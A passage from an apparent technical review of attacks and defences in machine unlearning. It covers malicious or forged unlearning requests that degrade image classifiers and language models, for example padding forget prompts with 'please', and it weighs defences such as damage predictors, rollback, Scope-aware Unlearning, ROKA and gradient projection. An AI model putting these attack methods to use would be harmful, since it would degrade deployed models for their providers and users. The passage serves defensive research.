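| Method and forget set | Forget score (lower is better) | Neighbour score | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
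| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia questions | 0.596 | 0.638 | 0.368 |
| Gradient ascent, MAGE | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.296 |
| NPO, Wikipedia questions | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.405 |
| NPO, MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |

With NPO, MAGE made the model forget far more about the targets, but the neighbour score fell almost as much as the forget score, and the TriviaQA score fell by more than half. MMLU fell by only about one point, so a provider that relied on it would have missed most of the damage. The TriviaQA score may have fallen because its questions, like MAGE's, are short and factual and often have a name as the answer. These two methods ran without the neighbour questions. When the researchers used those questions as retain data with gradient difference, the neighbour score was 0.584, but TriviaQA still fell to 0.247.

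Some attacks also need only a name, such as the one in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. Having the provider write the texts doesn't prevent that attack, and might help it by making the removal more thorough. Anyone can type a name, so the provider has to check that the sender represents the person or company named.

*From Anchors to Supervision* presents its system as a response to malicious requests, but its experiments include no attacker and measure forgetting and utility on ordinary targets. If the system accepts a free-text description along with the name, an attacker still controls some of the wording in the prompts.

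### Predicting the damage before unlearning

All these checks look at where a request came from or what it contains. Su and colleagues instead try to predict what it will do. Using the 100 Wikipedia forget sets from their damage measurements, they trained a predictor that estimates how much unlearning one set of passages will harm another. It predicts the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\Delta L_e}{\Delta L_f},$$

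where $\Delta L_e$ and $\Delta L_f$ are the rises in average loss per token on the evaluation set and the forget set. A value of 0 means that the evaluation set suffered no damage, and 1 means that it suffered as much as the forget set. For Llama with gradient ascent, the average damage to distant topics corresponds to a ratio of about 0.54.

The ratio measures how selective the unlearning is, not how much harm it does. A mild update and a very damaging one can have the same ratio, so to estimate the harm, a provider would also need to know how strongly it was going to unlearn.

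The predictor uses 80 features of the texts and of embeddings that represent their meaning. Some describe the forget set or the evaluation set alone, such as the length of its passages and how similar they are to one another. Others compare the two sets, such as the distance between their average embeddings and the ratio of their average lengths. None requires a trial run of unlearning or the model's gradients. The distance between the average embeddings had the strongest effect, and damage was smaller when the two sets were farther apart.

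Su and colleagues tested three kinds of predictor: ridge regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. In the *leave-one-domain-out* test, they trained the predictors on forget sets from eight topics, predicted the damage from forget sets on a ninth, and repeated this until each of the nine had been left out once. They set aside a tenth topic for a final test.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the predictions ranked the damage. It is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is no better than chance. In the leave-one-domain-out test, the best of the three predictors for each combination of model and method had a correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent, between 0.86 and 0.90 for UNDIAL, and at least 0.51 for NPO. But the paper also gives correlations of only 0.541, 0.557 and 0.591 for Llama, apparently from the same kind of test, and does not explain the difference.

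The choice of best predictor probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The paper's error measurements fit the higher figures better. In the leave-one-domain-out test, the best predictors explained 82% to 85% of the variation in damage on Llama, which implies an ordinary correlation above 0.9, so a rank correlation below 0.6 on the same predictions would be surprising. The lower figures might come from ranking items within smaller groups, where the easy contrast between nearby and distant topics disappears, but this is a guess.

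If the predicted and actual damage followed a normal distribution, predictions with a rank correlation of 0.9 would put about 86% of pairs of requests in the right order, compared with about 69% at a correlation of 0.55. A provider could rely on the more accurate predictions to decide which requests need a closer look, but with the less accurate ones it would often pick the wrong requests.

Performance also fell on the tenth topic, most sharply for NPO. On Llama with gradient ascent, the best predictor there explained 71% of the variation in damage.

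Su and colleagues did not test the predictor against an adversary. All their forget sets were ordinary passages on a single topic, and the predictor's features seem easy to evade. For example, adding "please" to a third of the texts would barely change their average embedding. The attack in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge* can use entities that share representations inside the model without being close in meaning, so a predictor that relies mainly on distance in meaning could rate a harmful request as safe.

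The predictor takes a lot of compute to train, though little to use. Su and colleagues needed 100 unlearning runs for each combination of model and method, which produced about 1.5 terabytes of saved weights per combination. A provider that changed its model or its unlearning method would probably have to repeat much of this work.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge* proposes a check that looks inside the model. The provider lists the entities it wants to protect and puts each one, along with each requested entity, into the same set of sentence templates. It then records the model's activations at the name in every layer and averages them over the templates. Raw activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the text says, so the method first *whitens* them, which removes the directions they all share. It flags two entities $a$ and $b$ if, in at least one layer $l$,

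$$\cos\!\left(C_l^{-1/2}h_a^{(l)},\;C_l^{-1/2}h_b^{(l)}\right)\ge 0.9,$$

where $h_a^{(l)}$ and $h_b^{(l)}$ are the averaged activations and $C_l$ is the covariance matrix of all the entities' activations in that layer.

The attacker in that paper uses the same measure to choose what to submit, so the provider has a good chance of spotting the overlap. The attacker also discards entities that overlap with the target in very many layers, because removing those tends to cause wider damage. The provider still unlearns the entities in a flagged request, then restores the protected ones while keeping the requested ones suppressed. The paper reports that this recovers most of the damaged knowledge. The main weakness is that the provider has to list the protected entities in advance, which means guessing what somebody might want to attack.

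### Testing the updated model and rolling it back

A provider can also unlearn a request on a copy of the model, test the copy, and keep the old weights if the results are bad. This doesn't require understanding the attack. Storage is a small problem for one model, since each saved copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama in Su and colleagues' experiments took about 15 gigabytes. Hu and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's performance after deployment.

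Checking a model's accuracy before release would easily stop the most destructive attacks, since nobody would release an image classifier whose accuracy had dropped from 87% to 4%. Smaller losses are harder to judge because honest requests cause them too. Huang and colleagues found 3.9-point swings in accuracy when they made random requests to forget ten images. Rejecting every drop of two points or more would block many honest requests, but allowing drops of up to five points would let an attacker take four at a time. The provider should also compare each new version with the original model, not just the previous version, because many small losses could otherwise add up without any single update failing the test.

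Narrow damage is a more serious problem. A provider can test an image classifier on each class separately, which would expose an attack on a single class. But it can't test every image, so it would probably miss camouflaged poisoning aimed at one picture. Accuracy tests would also miss the attack on uncertainty estimates in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities*. To catch that attack, the provider would have to check *calibration*, for example whether the model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. If the attack affects only a few chosen inputs, the average calibration over all inputs could hide it.

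Language models have no fixed list of classes that a provider could check one by one. A provider that tests only the entities named in a request will find them removed and report success, even if the model gives fluent but wrong answers about something else. Ko and colleagues argue that the provider should generate new questions for each unlearned model instead of relying on a fixed benchmark. Repeating their search for every request would take far more work than running a standard benchmark, and it could still miss failures.

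When a test fails, the provider can roll back to the old weights, but this restores the data that somebody asked it to remove. If the request was genuine, the provider may still have a legal duty to carry it out, and would then have to try a gentler method or retrain. It also can't keep the old weights forever, because they still contain whatever the model memorised.

Harmful requests are harder to identify when the provider processes many together. Suppose it processes 100 requests at once and the model then fails the test. If one request alone caused the damage, the provider could find it by repeatedly halving the group of possible causes, which takes about seven rounds of unlearning and testing. If a combination of requests caused the damage, this search might not find it. And if the provider notices the damage only after release, restoring the old weights also undoes every later deletion,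 which the provider then has to repeat.

Repairing the damaged model avoids a rollback but can bring back the forgotten material. After the Stealthy Attack, Ren and colleagues trained the models further on a separate set of invented authors. Llama recovered much of its ability to answer prompts containing the chosen words, but its recall of the forgotten answers rose from 0.087 to 0.343. Mistral recovered less on those prompts than it recalled of the forgotten answers. The effect of the repair also depended on the unlearning method. On Llama, it raised the score on prompts containing the chosen words to 0.731 after "I don't know" training, but left it almost unchanged at 0.221 after NPO.

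Jasiorski and colleagues propose *healing*, a more targeted repair for image classifiers. The provider holds back some examples before training. When somebody withdraws an item, the provider trains the model on the most similar example in this reserve, then removes that example from the reserve. In a stricter version, the provider finds a close "twin" for every training item that people are likely to withdraw.

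Training on close substitutes might repair the loss when an attacker withdraws a few especially useful examples. It seems less suited to forged requests, which can damage every class at once. It also requires a lot of spare data, and Jasiorski and colleagues found that its effectiveness varied. They acknowledge a paradox, because a close substitute restores some of what the model has just unlearned. That may not matter for a photograph of a common animal, but a close substitute for a photograph of someone's face could restore what that person wanted removed.

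## Can the training objective teach a model where forgetting should stop?

Ren and colleagues propose Scope-aware Unlearning as a remedy for their Stealthy Attack. Unlike the checks in the previous section, it changes the unlearning algorithm, by adding a term to the loss.

### Joining a forget prompt to a retain prompt

In each training batch, the method takes a prompt $x_f$ from the forget set and puts it in front of a retain prompt $x_r$ whose right answer is $y_r$. It then trains the model to give that answer. The full objective is

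$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_u(\theta)+\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x_f\oplus x_r)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the original objective (such as gradient difference, or NPO with a retain loss), $\oplus$ joins the two prompts, and $\eta$ controls how much the new term counts. The method needs no extra data because both prompts are already in the batch, but it can nearly double the amount of text the model has to process.

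Suppose someone requests that a model forget Ada Renn, an invented novelist, and rewords one question about her as "Could you please tell me where Ada Renn was born?" The batch also contains the retain question "What is the capital of Australia?" The joined prompt asks both questions, and training rewards the answer "Canberra". Partway through unlearning, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 when the Australia question is asked alone but only 0.05 in the joined prompt. The ordinary retain loss is then $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$, which is too small to change much. The loss on the joined prompt is $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.0$, which is multiplied by $\eta=5$ and adds 15 to the total loss.

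An ordinary retain loss doesn't penalise this failure because it is never computed on prompts that combine the two kinds of text. The forget term rewards ignorance when forgotten text is present, and the retain term rewards normal answers when it is absent. A model can satisfy both by acting ignorant only about Renn, or by acting ignorant whenever anything in the prompt resembles the forget set. The new term penalises the broader rule, which fails on every joined prompt.

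The provider doesn't need to know which common word an attacker has chosen. In the earlier example, "please" appeared in a third of the forget prompts and 1% of the retain prompts, so about 97% of the training prompts with that word rewarded ignorance. If the provider adds an equal number of joined prompts, about 34% of them also contain "please", and they all reward a normal answer. The share of prompts with "please" that reward ignorance then drops to about 49%.

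The new term also trains the model more on retain answers, with a weight of 2 to 12 on TOFU and 10 or 40 on RWKU, and the experiments don't fully separate this effect from the one described above. Ren and colleagues did not compare the term with an ordinary retain loss of the same weight. In the Canberra example, extra weight on a loss of 0.11 would achieve little, but this is inferred rather than measured.

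### Results under attack

Ren and colleagues tested the method against the Stealthy Attack. The table compares attacked models without and with the new term after a request to forget 10% of TOFU. All scores are ROUGE-L recall, which should be low for the forgotten answers and high elsewhere.

| Model and method | Prompts with the chosen words | Other prompts | Forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
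| Llama, gradient difference | 0.160 → 0.684 | 0.752 → 0.750 | 0.008 → 0.199 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.217 → 0.734 | 0.765 → 0.763 | 0.225 → 0.256 |
| Llama, "I don't know" | 0.164 → 0.596 | 0.574 → 0.689 | 0.029 → 0.029 |
| Mistral, gradient difference | 0.056 → 0.216 | 0.378 → 0.410 | 0.002 → 0.005 |
| Mistral, NPO | 0.012 → 0.198 | 0.584 → 0.438 | 0.068 → 0.007 |
| Mistral, "I don't know" | 0.192 → 0.373 | 0.515 → 0.455 | 0.027 → 0.029 |

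On Llama, the method undid the attack, as prompts containing the chosen words scored at least as well as they had after an honest request without the new term. On Mistral, it recovered only about a third of the lost score with NPO, just under half with gradient difference, and about three quarters with "I don't know" training.

According to the paper's summary, the method preserves performance on other prompts. That is roughly true for Llama in these runs, but Mistral's score on other prompts fell in five of six experiments, counting those in which it unlearned 5% of TOFU. The largest drop in the table is for Mistral with NPO, where the new term raises the average score only if more than about 44% of users' prompts contain the chosen words. A provider might still prefer to use the term, since the attacked model was almost useless on those prompts.

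The other clear drawback is weaker forgetting on Llama with gradient difference, where recall of the forgotten answers rose from 0.008 to 0.199. The result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.109). The weight $\eta$ was apparently 12 in this experiment, compared with 2 for the smaller request, where recall rose only to 0.020. Some of the increase may be harmless, because a fluent wrong answer shares some words with the right one, while gibberish scores near zero. An honest request with NPO also left recall at 0.199. But the probability of the right answers rose too, from almost zero to 0.095, so some of the knowledge may have come back.

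The method worked better on RWKU. Mistral's score with gradient difference rose from 0.289 to 0.797 on prompts with the chosen words, and from 0.559 to 0.835 on other prompts, which is close to its score before unlearning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the retain and forget texts differ more in RWKU than in TOFU, so training on one interferes less with the other. With NPO, Mistral's score on prompts with the chosen words rose only from 0.392 to 0.506, and recall of the forgotten material rose from 0.064 to 0.151.

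Low-rank updates gave similar results on Llama. With NPO, the score on prompts containing the chosen words rose from 0.345 to 0.763. However, the model still recalled nearly half of what it was meant to forget, as it did after an honest request.

All the results for the new term come from attacked requests. A provider that can't recognise an attack would have to use the term on every request, and its drawbacks for honest requests are unknown.

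### Training the model again afterwards

Further fine-tuning on another set of invented authors, the repair from the previous section, brought back forgotten answers. The new term kept recall of those answers lower. Averaged over the three unlearning methods, recall was 0.161 on Llama, compared with 0.343 after further fine-tuning, and 0.014 on Mistral, compared with 0.304.

Further fine-tuning did better on prompts without the chosen words, scoring 0.776 on Llama and 0.553 on Mistral, compared with 0.734 and 0.434 for the new term. It therefore looks like a good repair if the provider checks only ordinary prompts. The problem is probably that unlearning had suppressed the answers without erasing them, and further training on questions about authors weakens that suppression, whether "please" or a forgotten name triggers it.

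A repair can include a penalty for reviving the forgotten material. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* pairs such a repair with its detector for overlapping entities. The repair trains the model on the protected entities and on unrelated ones, while using gradient ascent to keep the requested entities suppressed. It also pushes the internal representations of the requested entities away from those of the protected ones. If part of the gradient for restoring a protected entity would also restore a requested one, the repair removes that part.

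These constraints helped. In one test on demographic groups, using Llama and NPO, training on the protected entities alone raised their score to 0.883 but left the requested entities at 0.583. With the full method, the protected entities scored 0.800 and the requested entities 0.367. In the main experiment on demographic groups, which used gradient ascent, the protected entities scored 0.850 before unlearning and 0.281 after it, then recovered to 0.781 with the constraints. The requested entities rose only from 0.382 to 0.460.

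On general knowledge, the trade-off was much worse. With Llama and NPO, the score for the requested entities rose from 0.294 to 0.585, which reversed more than half of the forgetting that an honest requester would have wanted. The tests also gave the provider an advantage, because its list of protected entities was the whole dataset from which the attacker's targets came.

### Better retain questions

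The boundary of forgetting also depends on what the retain set contains. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh et al., 2026) introduces SUITE, a training and test set built to mark that boundary more precisely. One of its four topics is the loss of the US space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The retain questions for this topic include some about the shuttle's earlier flights. Others have the same form as the forget questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, or share only a word with them, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.

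One experiment compared SUITE with a narrower training set that had only direct questions about the Challenger disaster and retain questions on related subjects. With five of the six unlearning methods, models trained on the narrower set failed to identify the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The word had appeared only in the forget data, so the models had learned to stop answering when they saw it. An attacker who pads a request with "please" relies on the same mistake.

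Before unlearning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 51.1% of the full range of retain questions correctly. After unlearning with gradient difference, its accuracy was 23.8% when trained on the narrower set and 45.2% when trained on SUITE. The share of target facts that some question could still draw out also fell, from 16% with the narrower set to 4% with SUITE. However, SUITE also contains more varied forget questions, so its retain questions may not account for all of the improvement. With NPO, the model forgot much more thoroughly when trained on SUITE, but its accuracy on retain questions hardly changed.

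Peleg and colleagues also pair each retain question with a forget question of the same form, such as two fill-in-the-blank sentences, so the model has to distinguish them by content. They report that this pairing helped all the methods they tested. Unlike Scope-aware Unlearning, their approach keeps the two questions in separate prompts.

Their own algorithm, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten topic and to keep its original predictions on retain questions. It also balances the two goals by multiplying the forget loss by

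$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the model's raw output scores, and $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. Without this factor, the forget loss dominates early in training, when the model still matches its original predictions on retain questions. After the Llama model had forgotten all four SUITE topics one after another, its accuracy on retain questions was 51.6%, compared with 53.2% before. On the questions closest to the forgotten topics, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, while NPO reduced it to 24.0%.

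The balancing factor would probably not stop an attack that does its damage in one large step, as the forged images did despite ordinary retain penalties. JensUn++ applies the factor only when both losses exceed a small threshold. Its retain loss, like the KL penalty, starts at zero, so the forget loss acts at full strength in the first step.

No adversary chose or corrupted the forget sets in these experiments. The researchers could guess that "Challenger" would cause trouble, but a provider facing an attacker would not know in advance to write retain questions containing "please". The provider could count the common words in each request and write retain questions containing the most frequent ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

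### Adding noise instead of forgotten text

Dang and colleagues train the model to tolerate forgotten words without showing it any joined prompts. A forgotten word in an ordinary question shifts the model's internal representation of that question. Their method, Random Noise Augmentation, imitates this shift by adding small random numbers to the representations of retain questions during training, while still training the model to predict normally. They report that this makes models much less sensitive to stray forgotten words, with little effect on forgetting or on ordinary retain questions.

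The supporting theory assumes that forgotten words shift the representation in random directions. This seems reasonable for a word that appears by accident, the case Dang and colleagues had in mind, since they assume users have no harmful intent. It is less plausible for a word that an attacker has put into a third of the forget texts, because repeated training might make that word's shift consistent in direction. Small random noise has only a small component in any particular direction, including that one.

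*ASRU* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, provides some evidence on joined prompts from outside Ren and colleagues' work. One experiment put a forget example and a retain example in the same prompt and rewarded the model for refusing one and answering the other. When the forget request covered 15% of the data, this improved forgetting compared with training on the examples separately, but performance on the retain set tended to suffer. The paper suggests that the two goals may produce conflicting gradients. The experiment does not directly test Scope-aware Unlearning, which rewards only the retain answer in a joined prompt, but it shows that joining prompts does not automatically protect retained knowledge.

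### Neural healing

ROKA, the defence by Shin and colleagues, looks for the items that unlearning is most likely to damage and trains the model to keep its predictions on them. They call this *neural healing* and describe it as the first method with a theoretical guarantee that unlearning preserves other knowledge.

The guarantee concerns an idealised network in which each piece of knowledge has its own weight. To forget a piece with weight $w_i$, the provider sets it to zero and divides its weight among the related pieces, or siblings, in proportion to their existing weights:

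$$\Delta w_j=w_i\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_{k\in\text{siblings}}w_k}.$$

Suppose three pieces have weights 2, 3 and 5, and the provider forgets the one with weight 2. The others grow to 3.75 and 6.25, so the total is still 10. But an input that depends only on the piece that had weight 3 now gets a 25% stronger response, which could change the model's prediction.

Shin and colleagues acknowledge that a direct implementation would be infeasible, because a real network spreads each piece of knowledge over millions of weights. The algorithm they ran uses a different procedure, and the guarantee does not cover it. When a request names a class to forget, each step works as follows:

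1. It draws a batch of data and picks one item, favouring those that the model most confidently assigns to the class.
2. For every item in the batch, it multiplies the input features by the gradient of the model's output, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the prediction.
3. It finds the items whose contributions are most similar to those of the chosen one.
4. It raises the loss on the chosen item and lowers the loss on its neighbours, using the model's own predictions as their labels.

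The published pseudocode takes the neighbours' labels from the current model, not the original. If an earlier step has already made the model label a dog as a horse, healing will reinforce the mistake. The pseudocode also doesn't exclude neighbours from the class being forgotten, so while unlearning one photograph of a cat, the algorithm may strengthen the label "cat" on another.

The *non-targeted* version is for requests that supply examples without naming a class. It fixes the labels at the start, which avoids reinforcing mistakes, but it draws its neighbours from the forget set itself. It therefore protects some of the data it is supposed to remove and uses no direct information about any other data. This may be why it often forgets less completely. On CIFAR-100 with the image classifier DeiT-tiny, it left 23.2% accuracy on the forgotten class and cut accuracy on the other classes from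 75.3% to 65.0%.

The next table gives results for the version that names a class, averaged over ten classes or subjects. For the other classes, the figure before unlearning is the accuracy on all classes. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

| Model and data | Forgotten class or subject | Other classes or subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny, CIFAR-100 | 73.0% → 0.1% | 74.5% → 72.4% |
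| ViT-base, CIFAR-100 | 89.5% → 15.9% | 89.9% → 88.4% |
| CLIP-base, CIFAR-100 | 62.0% → 0.0% | 54.7% → 80.6% |
| CLIP-base, Tiny-ImageNet | 46.8% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 44.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 25.7% → 25.6% | 25.9% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 52.2% → 51.5% | 49.6% → 49.6% |

The results for DeiT and ViT are good evidence that the method can remove a class from an ordinary image classifier with little damage to the other classes. Gradient ascent, by contrast, steadily reduced accuracy on the retained classes as the model forgot the target class.

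Shin and colleagues attribute CLIP's improvement on CIFAR-100 to healing, which they say passes the forgotten class's contribution on to the other classes. But removing a class can directly correct only the images that the model had wrongly given that label. Ten different classes together can account for at most 100% of a model's labels, so removing one of them frees at most 10% of the images on average, far too few to explain a gain of 26 points. More likely, CLIP, which had no special training for CIFAR-100, adapted to the dataset as it trained on its own predictions. If so, the gain is little evidence of how well healing preserves knowledge.

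The Llama results don't show successful unlearning. The 3-billion-parameter model's score fell by less than one percentage point on the subjects it was supposed to forget, and the 1-billion-parameter model was scoring close to chance on the four-choice questions before unlearning began. Shin and colleagues present the stable scores on other subjects as evidence that the method works, but a method that did nothing would have produced almost the same scores.

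### Healing against the indirect class attack

Shin and colleagues designed ROKA to stop their own indirect unlearning attack, so they repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on CLIP with healing. In the version that names a class, removing "ship" raised the share of images labelled "airplane" by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 49.6 under gradient ascent.

Removing "truck" still raised the share of images labelled "automobile" by 22.3 points, to 31.9%, compared with a 41.9-point rise under gradient ascent. Automobiles and trucks together make up only 20% of the images, so at least 11.9% of all images showed something else but were labelled "automobile". The smaller rise was therefore still enough to reduce accuracy on several other classes.

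The non-targeted version mostly changed which class gained the extra labels. Removing "ship" no longer made the model overuse "airplane", but it raised the share labelled "automobile" by 49.1 points. Two pairs of classes had rises of more than 25 points, the same number as with gradient ascent. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that poor or unbalanced data can lead to incomplete healing, especially in this version.

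### Attackers who know the defence

No one appears to have independently tested either Scope-aware Unlearning or ROKA. The joined prompts of Hu, Kale and colleagues would already serve as a benchmark for Scope-aware Unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls for tests against adaptive attackers, mainly those who try to recover forgotten knowledge, but the same standard makes sense for attackers who try to cause damage.

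ROKA's CIFAR-10 experiment comes close to such a test, because it covers every class an attacker could ask to have removed. An attacker who knew the provider used the non-targeted version could choose "ship". But the experiment does not cover forged images, which can be optimised to damage the whole model. Healing protects only the neighbours it finds in each batch, and an informed attacker could look for images that cause damage outside those neighbours.

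The attacker in Ren and colleagues' experiments did not adapt to the new loss term. The term rewards correct answers only to questions from the provider's retain set, so an attacker might target prompts of a kind the set lacks, such as requests for computer code. The attack that removes real entities to damage another one may also still work. Questions about the damaged entity need not contain any forgotten text, and the model learns nothing about that entity from joined prompts unless the entity is in the retain set.

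## Can limits on the weight update contain the damage?

Scope-aware Unlearning and ROKA change the training objective. A provider can also restrict how the weights change, whatever the forget set contains, by removing certain directions from each update, limiting how far the weights move, or letting only some of them change. Almost all the evidence for such limits involves honest requests.

### Removing the retain gradients from the update

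Gradient projection targets the first term of the loss expansion, the dot product between the forget gradient and the gradient of the data to be protected. Suppose the provider computes the gradients $g_1,\dots,g_k$ of $k$ retained items. It finds perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same directions, puts them in the columns of a matrix $Q$, and replaces the forget gradient with

$$g_f^{\perp}=g_f-QQ^{\top}g_f .$$

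This removes the part of $g_f$ that lies in the span of the retain gradients. What is left is perpendicular to every $g_i$, so after a step of size $\eta$ the loss on item $i$ changes by

$$\Delta L_i\;\approx\;\eta\,\underbrace{g_i^{\top}g_f^{\perp}}_{=\,0}+\tfrac12\,\eta^2\,(g_f^{\perp})^{\top}H_i\,g_f^{\perp}.$$

The first-order harm is gone, but the curvature term remains. If an item's gradient lies partly outside the span of the protected gradients, its first-order term may also be nonzero. A batch of 32 retained items protects at most 32 directions, in a model that may have billions of weights.

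In the earlier example, the retain loss had curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another, and the step size was 0.1. Suppose two retained items have gradients of +1 and −1 along the flatter direction, and the model fits all the others perfectly, so their gradients are zero. A forget gradient of length 1, with a tenth of its squared length in the steeper direction, would change the two items' losses by about +0.095 and −0.095 to first order. Projection cancels both changes, but the average retain loss still rises by 0.050, compared with about 0.055 without projection. The steep curvature comes from the items with zero gradients, so projection does not remove the part of the update in that direction.

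Real gradients are rarely exactly zero, and much of the curvature of common losses lies along the gradients of individual items. Projecting out many of these gradients could therefore remove steep directions too. Projecting out only a small batch will leave most of the steep directions in place.

In the idealised case of a model at an exact minimum, the forget gradient of a genuine request is a combination of the retain gradients, so projecting them all out would remove the entire first step. A forged item's gradient can point elsewhere, so part of it can survive the projection. Practical methods avoid this problem because they use small batches and models that have not reached a minimum.

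### Protecting what each layer receives

*Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) applied projection to image classifiers, protecting the inputs that each layer receives when the model processes retained data. If a layer multiplies its input $r$ by a weight matrix $W$, an update with $\Delta W\,r=0$ leaves the layer's output for that input unchanged. If every layer that changes satisfies this condition exactly for all retained inputs, the model's answers on retained data stay the same however large the step is, so there is no curvature term. An item that the model fits perfectly still constrains the update, because its layer inputs are not zero.

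A layer with 1,000 input dimensions has no free direction left for the update once the retained inputs span all 1,000. Hoang and colleagues therefore protect only the main directions, which together account for a set share of the variation in the inputs, so the protection is approximate.

In tests, the method unlearned 500 images of one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier in 88 seconds, compared with 1,021 seconds for retraining. The classifier's error was then 9.9% on both the forgotten images and the test images, compared with 9.3% and 9.8% after retraining. Its error on the retain set stayed near zero.

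The method was meant for providers that no longer have their training data, which gives attackers a chance to submit forged images. The provider stores a summary of the layer inputs for the whole training set. For each request, it subtracts the inputs produced by the submitted images and protects the directions that remain. Suppose the training data have a total squared activation of 100 in some direction, and the attacker's real images contributed 5. If altered copies produce 60, the provider calculates that the retained data account for 40 instead of 95, and it may stop protecting that direction. Ten images probably couldn't do this to a feature that thousands of training images share, but they might do it to a rare one. Hoang and colleagues did not test forged uploads.

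By 2026, researchers had applied the idea to larger models, usually calling it *null-space* unlearning. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) confines a small added update to directions outside the main retained ones. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) does something similar for the visual part of models that handle images and text. Its "null space" consists of the directions in which retained activations vary least, so retained inputs can still have small components there.

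The protected directions can also go out of date. *GRIP* (2026) applies a null-space limit to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Retained representations drift during unlearning, so GRIP keeps adjusting its record of the directions to protect. Belieni and colleagues' method protects earlier deletions from later ones, but it records the activations for each request only once. They claim protection only to first order, and the record becomes less accurate as the weights change.

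Protecting every past request could let an attacker fill up the protected space by filing many varied requests, leaving little room for later, honest ones. Nobody appears to have tried this attack.

### What projection achieved on honest requests

Gradient rectified unlearning, or GRU, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, developed for language models, projects only when the two goals conflict. If $g_r$ is a running average of recent retain gradients, the update direction is

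$$\tilde g_f=g_f-\frac{\max(g_r^{\top}g_f,\,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r .$$

GRU does not change a step that would lower the retain loss, so it does not block a genuine request in the idealised case above.

GRU helped a lot on TOFU. After Llama 2 7B unlearned 5% of the authors by gradient ascent, its model utility was zero without GRU and 0.519 with it, compared with 0.633 before unlearning. Forget quality also improved but stayed below the 0.05 threshold. GRU helped much less when the same researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Before unlearning, that model answered 63.7% of the hazardous biology questions and 58.1% of MMLU correctly, and guessing would score about 25% on either.

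| Method | Hazardous biology, without → with GRU | MMLU, without → with GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 24.7% → 28.5% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 24.7% | 25.9% → 30.0% |
| NPO | 26.6% → 25.6% | 30.3% → 37.0% |
| NPO with retain loss | 27.1% → 26.4% | 47.2% → 50.3% |

Most of the lost general ability did not return, even though no one had tampered with the request. This is probably because the retain examples in TOFU closely resemble much of the utility test, whereas MMLU spans dozens of subjects that a retain batch may not cover. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends critically on the quality of the retain data.

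GRU's theorem also guarantees only that, under certain conditions on the step size and curvature, a projected step leaves the retain loss no higher than the unprojected step would have. If a forged request makes the unprojected step disastrous, the projected step can do nearly as much damage and still satisfy the theorem.

For providers with no retain data, the same paper proposes a variant that unlearns each item in the forget set while protecting the others. It preserved more utility than NPO on TOFU (0.47 compared with 0.29 for the 10% split on Llama). But an attacker who submits the unlearning request would also control the data that define the protection.

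Averaging the retain gradients can hide a conflict, as the items with gradients of +1 and −1 show. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) presents OrthoGrad, which projects out each retain item's gradient separately. The paper tests it on a small speech recogniser that had to forget one speaker, and measures how many words the model then got wrong in other people's speech. The original model got 11.1% wrong. Projection against the average gradient raised this to 29.4%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across five speakers. Separate projection gave 26.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so the damage was much more predictable but only slightly smaller. The error fell to 14.0% only when separate projection was combined with low-rank updates and training on the retain data.

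Shamsian and colleagues also tested substitute retain data, which a provider may have to use. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 but took the retain images from the same classes in ImageNet. Unlearning a random set of images lowered the classifier's test accuracy from 82.0% to 68.4%. The method still had the best score of those they compared on their combined measure of forgetting and accuracy.

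Even when a gradient is perpendicular to the retain gradient, the optimiser can turn it into an update that is not. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales the gradient separately for each weight. For example, the step (1, 1) is perpendicular to the retain gradient (1, −1), but if Adam multiplies the first number by ten, the step becomes (10, 1) and the dot product is 9 rather than 0. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, account for this rescaling in their projection. They prove that an update causes no first-order change in the loss on any retained item exactly when it is perpendicular, in this adjusted sense, to all the retain gradients.

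The GU method often helped on honest requests. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned 5% of TOFU with SimNPO, adding GU lowered a measure of how easily the model reproduced the forgotten answers from 0.247 to 0.109, and raised the same measure for retained answers from 0.607 to 0.798. But with NPO on the same model and split, adding GU made both retained answers and overall utility slightly worse.

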